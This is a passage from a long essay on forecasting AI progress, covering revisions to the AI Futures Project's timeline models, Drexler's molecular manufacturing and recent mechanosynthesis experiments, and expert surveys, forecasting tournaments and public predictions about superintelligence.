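(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 29%

This calculation treats the 1.7 as certain, but METR was unsure of both numbers behind it. With an overall speedup of 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, it gives only 1.24. Someone who trusted the model should also have doubted the measurement. If METR would report such a speedup 80% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the report would raise the probability that the speedup is real from 4% to only 25%.

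Lifland and colleagues mostly believed METR and concluded that their model had been wrong, which is defensible because METR had seen Anthropic's records and many of the model's inputs were guesses. But they then reran the old model, kept only the simulations that matched the speedup of 1.7, and got a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Those simulations are a weak basis for a date, because they come from the edge of the distribution produced by a model they had just concluded was wrong. Requiring the simulations to also match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later.

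The authors also used other methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. These methods use much of the same information about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The authors also investigated why their model had failed but could not reach a firm conclusion.

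In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought many people were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, and that some were now overreacting.

### Responsiveness or overconfidence?

Large revisions don't by themselves show that a forecaster was overconfident. Lifland's August forecast for an Automated Coder had an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. With a range that wide, moderately strong evidence can move the median by several years without contradicting the original forecast.

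Kokotajlo also said in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post that he would expect earlier dates if benchmark trends kept their pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. Progress stayed fast, and he moved his dates earlier, as he had said he would. People who only want to defend a date rarely say in advance what would change their minds.

Kokotajlo's forecasts also show signs of overconfidence. In August, he became slightly more confident because three methods of predicting when an Automated Coder would arrive agreed, but within three months the model behind them had failed its test. The model had predicted too little progress, so its failure doesn't support the view that his dates are too early, but it does count against his narrow range.

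The updates may also have been too slow. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. The revisions of April, August and November 2026 all moved the dates earlier. By chance alone, the second and third would match the first a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence. But in December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information and expected his next update to be toward earlier dates, and his forecast should already have reflected that expectation.

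The revisions matter most to someone who needs a probability for a fixed period. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave roughly even odds to an Automated Coder by the end of 2029. Eight months later he gave nearly 90%, though by then he was explicitly assuming that nobody would slow AI down. Lifland's probability rose only to about 50%. A reader who took Kokotajlo's 90% at face value would have been relying on a new estimate from a model that failed its next test.

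## Molecular engineering as a prerequisite

The AI Futures Project's models end with superintelligent software, which could design new machines but would still need a way to make them. Ordinary factories and chip plants take years to build. Molecular manufacturing, which means building products molecule by molecule, is the most ambitious proposal for removing that delay. By 2026 one laboratory could place pairs of carbon atoms in chosen positions, a few at a time, but nobody could make a machine this way.

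### What Drexler proposed

Drexler presented the idea to a general audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which later appeared as *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2023). He wrote that every technology from flint axes to silicon chips handles atoms in bulk. Chemists mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random, so they can seldom choose which hydrogen atom to replace on a large molecule with a hundred of them on its surface. Drexler wanted a machine with positional control, which would hold the large molecule and press a small reactive one against exactly the right spot.

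Drexler's main evidence that molecular engineering could work was the ribosome, a molecular machine in living cells that reads instructions from RNA and joins amino acids in the right order to make a protein. Ribosomes can only make chains of amino acids. Drexler imagined a far more general device, the assembler, which could bond many kinds of molecules into almost any stable pattern, including another assembler.

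Drexler worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992) and summarized the design in a debate with the chemist Richard Smalley, published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). The design is a desktop factory with no living cells and no swarms of tiny robots. The smallest devices join molecules into parts, conveyors carry the parts away, and larger devices combine them into products. A moving part shrunk by a factor of a million can repeat its motion a million times as often, and a factory's output per kilogram of machinery rises by the same factor. Drexler expected each device to perform around a million operations a second.

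Even at that speed, one device could make almost nothing. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so placing them one at a time would take

5 × 10²² / 10⁶ = 5 × 10¹⁶ seconds

or 1.6 billion years. A quadrillion (10¹⁵) devices would need 50 seconds. People could never build that many individually, but if the devices could copy themselves, one would become a quadrillion after about 50 doublings. For this reason the whole proposal depends on machines that build machines.

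Drexler's writings describe a series of steps from chemistry to a general assembler:

1. Design proteins or similar molecules that fold into a chosen shape.
2. Combine them into molecular machines that work in liquid.
3. Use these machines, or a microscope that can move single atoms, to control where a reaction happens.
4. Repeat such reactions under program control, with few enough errors to finish a solid three-dimensional object.
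5. Build machines from tougher materials, such as diamond, that don't need water and can survive heat.
6. Have these machines make complete copies of themselves.
7. Organize vast numbers of them into a factory.

He expected each step to bring the next within reach and to pay for itself.

### Does a Singularity need it?

Contributors to Hanson's 1998 discussion disagreed about this. Max More wrote that unless molecular manufacturing and advanced robotics arrived before superintelligence, physical changes would take time, however clever the new minds were.

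Nick Bostrom thought it hardly mattered whether superintelligence or molecular manufacturing came first, because either would soon lead to the other. A superintelligence should be able to develop molecular manufacturing quickly. Molecular manufacturing would provide computers powerful enough for people to create a superintelligence, either by training AI or by copying human brains into software.

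But Bostrom thought superintelligence mattered more than molecular manufacturing. With superintelligence alone, the world might still change radically in a very short time, though nobody could turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days. With molecular manufacturing alone, progress would be very fast by ordinary standards, but he expected no Singularity, because people would still have to design all the complicated things the machines could make. Vernor Vinge agreed. He thought tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off.

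Anders Sandberg gave an example of what happens when a needed invention is late. Moore's law seemed to require molecular-scale chip components by about 2020. He imagined that nanotechnology could not supply them until 2030. Chipmakers might lower their expectations while programmers wrote more efficient software, or the industry might turn to large numbers of processors working in parallel. By 2030 computing might have changed so much that the new chips no longer fitted its direction.

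The industry turned to parallel processors, which proved well suited to training neural networks. AI therefore reached its present level without molecular manufacturing, and forecasters should be wary of calling any single invention indispensable. Programmers could split their calculations among many chips, but for physical change it is harder to see what would replace a factory that builds factories.

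Whether a Singularity needs molecular manufacturing depends on how much change counts as one. Existing laboratories and factories may be enough if it means decades of progress in mathematics, software and drug design within a few years. If it also means rebuilding most of the physical economy within months, people will need something like Drexler's machines.

### Smalley's objections

Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought assemblers were physically impossible. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a machine would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

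Drexler replied in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes have none. Atoms in a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbors, so a machine needs to control only the position of the molecule as a whole.

Smalley then raised a different objection. An assembler that works like an enzyme needs water, he wrote, and machines that need water cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern industry. If the assembler works without water, he argued, Drexler needed to explain an entirely new kind of chemistry to chemists.

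Drexler answered that chemists could choose suitable molecules and that positional control would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules away. He cited the calculations in *Nanosystems*.

In the final reply of the exchange, Smalley still objected that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, because the result depends on the motion of many atoms at once. He accepted that some reactions might work, but expected "a very, very short list". Drexler's calculations answered the claim of impossibility well, but only experiments could show how many reactions would work.

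The physicist Richard Jones took a position between them. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he agreed that people will be able to make machines that work at the level of single molecules, since cells are full of such machines. But he has long argued that soft, flexible machines like those in cells suit that scale better than tiny rigid gears.

The US Congress asked for an official judgment, but the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) did not give a yes or no. It found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, and compared them to Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on rockets. But showing that a structure would be stable doesn't show how to make it, and making these structures required tools that did not exist. The report concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or speed that such systems would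 eventually achieve. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

That was a sensible verdict in 2006. Like the rocket equation, Drexler's physics gave no date.

### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

The demonstrations eventually came from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Its researchers practise mechanosynthesis, the use of mechanical force to make or break chemical bonds at a chosen position.

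Since around 1990, researchers have moved single atoms with scanning tunneling microscopes, which hold a sharp tip just above a surface and measure the tiny current between them. Researchers seldom know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, so they cannot reliably repeat a reaction with it. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this by swapping the positions of the tip and the building site. They covered a silicon surface sparsely with identical upright molecules, each of which serves as a sharp tip of known structure, and built on the flat end of the probe above.

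Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the method to add carbon. They worked in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, or −269 °C, and repeated this procedure:

1. Remove two hydrogen atoms from the building site, which leaves two silicon atoms ready to bond.
2. Choose a tool molecule that carries a pair of carbon atoms, and remove the iodine atom that protects them.
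3. Line up the tool with the site and switch off the voltage.
4. Push the two together, 50 trillionths of a meter deeper each time, and take an image after every attempt until the carbon has moved across.
5. Go to a fresh tool molecule, which shows the result and can deliver the next pair.

They drew an X out of nine pairs of carbon atoms and also added carbon to carbon to make four-atom chains. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), the same company removed silicon atoms, about ten in succession in its largest structures.

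| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Add a carbon pair to bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Add a carbon pair to a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Add a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the neighboring pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Remove one silicon atom, with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

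These results settle part of the dispute in Drexler's favor. Smalley had doubted that precise chemistry could work with only dry surfaces and a vacuum, and the company did it with only those. The two rates for adding a carbon pair also support Drexler's reply that chemists could change the conditions when a reaction went wrong. Foresight Institute's *Nanotech Roadmap 2007 WG Proc* (2007) had listed three requirements for assembly: a place where the new atoms can bond, a way to deliver them, and protection from unwanted reactions. Carbon can bond in several places on bare silicon, but on the prepared surface hydrogen covers everything except the intended site.

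Smalley's doubts about the number of usable reactions have held up better. So far the company has shown only that it can remove hydrogen, remove silicon and add pairs of carbon atoms.

The next obstacle is error. The four steps that build two neighboring chains would all succeed about 70% of the time:

0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84 = 0.70

That is good enough for eight atoms. At 95% per step, however, a hundred steps would all succeed only 0.6% of the time. An even chance of completing a thousand steps without a mistake would require an error rate below 0.07%. The perfect record for removing silicon doesn't show that the company has reached that rate, because 163 successes in a row are consistent with an error rate of nearly 2%. Error correction could help. Cells proofread their DNA as they copy it, and some make less than one mistake in 100 billion operations. Blue and colleagues showed a crude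 form of correction when they picked up silicon atoms that had come loose.

The process is also slow, because each tool molecule delivers only one pair before the researchers move to another. The microscope is a large laboratory instrument, and the structures are still nearly flat. In terms of Drexler's steps, the company can control where a reaction happens but has yet to build a solid three-dimensional object, let alone a moving part.

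### Other routes

Molecules that assemble themselves avoid the slow process of placing atoms one at a time. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, a long strand of DNA folds into a planned shape when researchers add short strands that bind to specific parts of it. A typical structure is about 100 nanometers across, and a single test tube can produce billions. In 2018, researchers in Munich used DNA to build a robotic arm 25 nanometers long and moved it with electric fields. *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), an automatically compiled digest, lists design rules for faster folding and a way to plan structures about a micrometer across.

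DNA can hold other molecules in position to within a few nanometers, which is at least ten times the distance between bonded atoms. Nobody has yet used a DNA machine to build a solid object atom by atom. The National Research Council committee also explained that simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so as the number of parts grows, the share of finished objects without a serious defect falls towards zero. Researchers can remove defective parts at each stage, but this makes the process more complicated.

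Drexler proposed starting with proteins. In 1986 biochemists couldn't predict how a natural protein would fold, and some had given up hope of designing new ones soon. Drexler argued that design would be easier than prediction, because engineers could choose proteins whose folding was easy to predict, and he was right. David Baker's group made a protein with a shape unknown in nature in 2003. No AI system reliably predicted the shapes of most natural proteins until Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did in 2020.

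AI has since made protein design much faster. Baker's group now uses it to design enzymes, including some reported in 2025 that carry out multi-step reactions. Each protein is a few nanometers across, but bacteria can make enormous numbers of copies. The group has also designed protein rotors that fit around axles, though random molecular motion, rather than a motor, turns them. The missing invention is a programmable protein machine that adds one small molecule after another to a solid object. The ribosome shows that a programmable molecular machine is possible, but nobody has designed one that builds in three dimensions.

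Automated laboratories could speed up work on all these routes. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, where AI plans the experiments and robots mix and heat powders, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists disputed whether any of them were new. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments on more than 36,000 mixtures for a robotic laboratory and reduced the cost of producing a protein by 40%. These laboratories handle powders and liquids in bulk, and no published system runs a whole program of mechanosynthesis, from designing the tool molecules to checking the product, without people.

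### The record of the forecasts

In 1986 Drexler wrote that assemblers and related inventions would "sweep the world within ten to fifty years". That means between 1996 and 2036, so the forecast has ten years left to come true. According to Elon University's archive of predictions, he said in *Wired* in 1993 that he expected miniaturization trends to bring devices of molecular size around 2015, when a million 1993 supercomputers could fit in a pocket. A phone in 2015 was roughly as fast as a handful of 1993 supercomputers.

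Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, clean up the environment and overcome disease. With three years of the decade left, the field's leading company has an X made of 18 carbon atoms.

The National Research Council committee made a more cautious projection about chipmaking. In 2006 the narrowest wires on a chip were about 90 nanometers wide. If that width kept halving every five years, it would reach 5.6 nanometers in 2026 and the size of an atom in 2046. The narrowest wires in 2026 are roughly 10 nanometers wide, so progress is almost one halving behind that trend, even though the industry spends more than $100 billion a year on new plants and equipment.

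Intermediate steps were also late. Drexler quoted William Rastetter of the biotechnology company Genentech, who asked in the early 1980s whether designing an enzyme from scratch was ten or fifteen years away and answered, "Perhaps not that long." In 2008, Baker's group and its collaborators reported the first computer-designed enzymes for reactions that no natural enzyme catalyzes, but these were weak catalysts.

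During their debate, Drexler reminded Smalley of Smalley's own rule of thumb that a scientist who says something is possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, and one who says it is impossible is probably wrong. The record of mechanosynthesis so far fits both parts of the rule.

### How much can faster thinking help?

The company's history suggests a slow pace. *Frontiers of Longevity Science* describes a chemist who joined the company's predecessor, Nanofactory Corporation, in 2008. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017, and the main results came in 2026, eighteen years after he joined. According to *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview of the experiments, the work also drew on more than two decades of theory by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two of the company's authors.

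AI could do the theory much faster, but experiments would still take time. Suppose the rest of the program would take human researchers 30 years, half of it spent on theory and half on building equipment and running experiments. If AI reduced the time spent on theory to nothing, 15 years would be left. To finish in four years, AI would also have to make the experimental work almost four times as fast.

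Cowie and colleagues' work is good evidence that experiments will remain necessary. When they pull the tool away, either the carbon-germanium bond breaks, which leaves the carbon on the building site, or the carbon-silicon bond breaks, which does not. They wanted the carbon-germanium bond to break, but they calculated that it was slightly stronger than the other, at 5.200 electronvolts compared with 5.139. In the experiment, the carbon-germanium bond was still the one that usually broke. A better calculation might have predicted this, but they had to run the experiment to find out.

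Drexler's steps also have to happen in order, because each generation of machines builds the next. Laboratories can test many tool molecules at once, but they can't use a machine that nobody has made yet. If five generations remain and each takes at least a year to build and debug, the program will take at least five years, however intelligent its planners are.

The best counterargument is that progress has been slow mostly because so few people were trying. Cowie and colleagues' paper has about 50 authors, all at one company, which depended on funding from the Canadian government and a banknote printer. An AI company could afford hundreds of such microscopes and run them day and night. Better judgment would also make many experiments unnecessary. Blue and colleagues had a tool that sometimes left carbon behind instead of removing silicon. They calculated that replacing its germanium atom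 with carbon would make a stronger bond. They made that change and shortened the tool's legs, and the new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts. A superintelligence might find changes like these every day. It might also skip some of Drexler's steps, for example by designing proteins that bacteria can make within days.

This argument makes it plausible that AI could cut development time from decades to years. It gives much less reason to expect months, because nobody has shown how to avoid building several generations of machines, and even a perfect design needs testing. A general assembler by 2030 therefore looks unlikely, though one could still be built by then if a superintelligence arrived early enough.

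When Bostrom wrote in 1998, nobody knew whether AI or molecular engineering would come first. It is now fairly clear that AI is far ahead. More's argument implies that physical change takes longer when AI comes first, since a superintelligence would begin with ordinary laboratories and factories.

A forecaster who thinks a Singularity requires molecular manufacturing should include that delay in her probability. Say she gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and thinks it would then have a 20% chance of producing a working molecular factory by the end of 2030. If she neglects the small chance of getting there by other paths, her probability for such a Singularity by 2030 is

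0.5 × 0.2 = 10%

Even if she were certain of superintelligence by 2028, it would rise only to 20%.

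## Expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and public predictions

Many people would take the 50% for superintelligence in that example from experts. AI researchers have been answering large surveys about when AI will reach various milestones since 2016. Their answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded, and they have underestimated recent progress. The heads of AI companies have more often overestimated how fast AI would advance.

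### The surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The team offered payment, and 2,778 researchers took part, 15% of those contacted.

Respondents were randomly assigned to forecast one of two events. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that machines can do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two events should happen at about the same time, but the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

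Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. The occupations group first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to go, which may have made them think of the hardest cases. Only the tasks group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance of it happening within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

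Respondents saw a randomly chosen wording, so the groups would presumably have given similar answers to the same question. A researcher who answered "2047" might therefore have said 2040 or 2057 if the question had come in the other form. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so few had a considered date to report. A large sample averages out random variation in individual answers, but it can't remove an error that the wording causes in everyone's.

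The headline date of 2047 also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's three answers, averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50%, rather than taking the median of the researchers' dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment. For example, if three researchers give an event probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, the mean is 33% and the median is 10%.

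The newest round dates from December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organizers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. They analyzed 1,580 of these after removing responses from people they had invited by mistake.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap |
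|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The predicted date for all tasks barely changed for six years, then moved 18 years earlier between mid-2022 and the end of 2024. The newest answers are now two years old. Both events are also harder to achieve than a Superhuman AI Researcher, because they require physical work such as surgery.

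Grace and colleagues also asked about an intelligence explosion, in which technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent gave roughly even odds that the argument for one was broadly correct. But the median estimate was only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Someone who held these median views would expect superintelligence long after 2047.

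A much smaller poll shows how opinion may have changed since. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 22% thought that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Yet 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the researchers must think that AGI needs a breakthrough but is at most five years away.

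### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers who know AI well may still be poor forecasters. Philip Tetlock helped organize the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared experts with superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests, mostly about geopolitics. According to Grace and colleagues, it included 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 experts on existential risk in general.

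Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated them within their own group, either superforecasters or experts, and finally worked in mixed teams. They could win prizes for accuracy and for explaining their reasons well. Months of debate did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

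Nobody can check those numbers yet, but the tournament also had short-term questions. In 2025 the organizers compared the forecasts with what AI had achieved:

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
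| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters' median date for Olympiad gold was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. Two AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

Experts gave every one of these outcomes at least twice the probability that superforecasters did. If the four outcomes had been independent, the combined result would have been about 65 times more likely under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. But the same improvement in language models caused all four, so the experts' advantage is much smaller than that. Across all the tournament's short-term questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in some climate technologies, such as cheap green hydrogen.

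Superforecasters often do well by assuming that things will go on much as before, which has the same weakness as relying on base rates. The tournament result is a good reason to give their forecasts of AI benchmarks less weight. It is weaker evidence about the date of a Singularity, because the organizers found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risk.

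### Later panels and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute, the nonprofit that ran the tournament, began regular surveys in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three.

Summaries can misreport even careful forecasts. *Introducing LEAP* stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and collapses years of research into days and weeks. A reader objected that the panelists had actually estimated what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best match among three scenarios. People might choose it as the closest match even if AI had written no good novels. The institute later corrected the wording.

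The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

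The 2050 date is a median that assumes a condition with an 80% chance of being met, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The chance by 2039 is about 20%, and the overall median is in the late 2050s.

The panel also rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave a 35% chance to "technology of the century", like electricity, and 11% to the top level, which is comparable to the rise of humans and is the closest thing in these surveys to a Singularity. Superforecasters gave the top level 8.5%.

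These forecasts are slower than the trend in time horizons implies. When the survey began, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030. At METR's slow rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours in September 2027. The experts must have expected a sharp slowdown or paid little attention to the trend. They also expected a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

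Metaculus, a website where anyone can post a forecast and revise it at any time, has given earlier dates. Grace and colleagues report that its median for general AI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Around the end of 2024, its users gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. Because half the probability lay beyond 2031, even this early median was far from a confident forecast for 2030.

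Individual forecasters who publish full probability distributions also tend to have wide ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, puts the chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He leaves room after 2045 for the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". He also distinguishes ability from use, giving only a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs within three years of becoming able to do 90% of them.

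### Public predictions of 2026

The predictions that reach the news are often less precise:

| Forecaster | Event | Stated probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, February | Early versions of true superintelligence within "a couple of years" | "may" | The current trajectory continues |
| Paul Christiano, September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term | "meaningful risk" | None given |
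| Paul Christiano, November | A disaster that kills very large numbers of people, or the overthrow of the government, in six months | "a reasonable chance" | None given |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, November | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Likely | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo and coauthors, November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 | 35–65% | The same |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, November | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | A little under 50% | No collective slowdown |

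Altman made his prediction at a summit in New Delhi. The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026) reports that he expected superintelligence to eventually do better research than the best scientists, and admitted he could be wrong about the timing. He added that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside them. He gave no probability for either event, so nobody can use these predictions to judge his calibration.

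Christiano helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and sits on OpenAI's board. Chivers (2026) reported his September statement in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, and Mother Jones reported his statement about six months, which he made in a personal capacity. He was warning about a danger, and a danger can deserve urgent attention even if its probability is only 5%. A "reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%, so it does not amount to a forecast that the event is likely.

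Kokotajlo's forecast is much easier to test, but he also described it in stronger words than his numbers support. He wrote that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all". Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave probabilities of up to 65% for a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and even at 65% a forecaster should expect to be wrong about one time in three. Mowshowitz warned in thezvi against the opposite mistake of giving superintelligence in 2027 no serious chance.

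The skeptics also differ among themselves. Ege Erdil, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, gives no date. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says that claims about AI ending humanity must be falsifiable to count as science. Her standard is fair for all these predictions. Kokotajlo's prediction comes closest to meeting it, because by January 2028 people will be able to see whether AI has taken over research at the leading companies.

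In the same report, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that making a designed virus would be far harder than designing it, because every step has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions. This objection applies to one particular disaster and leaves open how soon AI might outthink researchers, but it supports the view that physical change would lag behind.

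One disappointing product, GPT-5, could not refute in 2025 a forecast for 2027, but some skeptics concluded too early that it had. Lovely reports in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI effectively disproved after the release.

### Errors in both directions

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress more than AI experts did. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July.

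The largest error was in mathematics. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, the researchers' median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came in November 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. Experts disagree so widely that anyone can find one to support a favored date.

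Famous predictions have mostly failed the other way. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The other four were too optimistic:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected it to write 90% of code by 2025.
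- Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably unusually bold. Todd judges company leaders less harshly, finding that what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and eighteen. If Altman's "couple of years" stretched in the same proportion, early superintelligence would arrive between 2028 and 2032. But a pattern found in predictions about the next few months may not hold for a technology that nobody has invented yet.

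*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and by July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. Kokotajlo's later model, however, predicted slower progress than occurred.

The accuracy of recent forecasts doesn't show whose long-range dates to trust. When Epoch AI examined forecasts of AI progress in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Lifland and Erdil can agree about next year's AI test scores and still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how much high scores will change the rest of the world.

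### Motives, selection and shared sources

Commercial interest is the most obvious reason to discount a forecast. Altman's company needs investors, and predicting that superintelligence is two years away gives them a good reason to invest now. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s remark that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing".

Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, suspects the same of AI specialists who forecast the economy. He describes a survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues of economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. Only the AI specialists expected economic growth above 4% a year, even if AI made rapid progress by 2030. They may know more about AI than the economists do, or they may be promoting their investments, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. The other groups evidently did not expect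 a Singularity even in the rapid scenario, since progress far faster than before should raise growth above 4%.

Interests can also favor late dates. People who want to avoid regulation benefit if voters think powerful AI is far away, while groups that warn of a takeover attract more attention if it seems near. A forecast deserves more trust when it goes against the forecaster's interest. Christiano has called for a pause in AI development, which would cost OpenAI a lot of money. That is good evidence that he is sincere, but sincere people have been wrong about AI since the 1950s.

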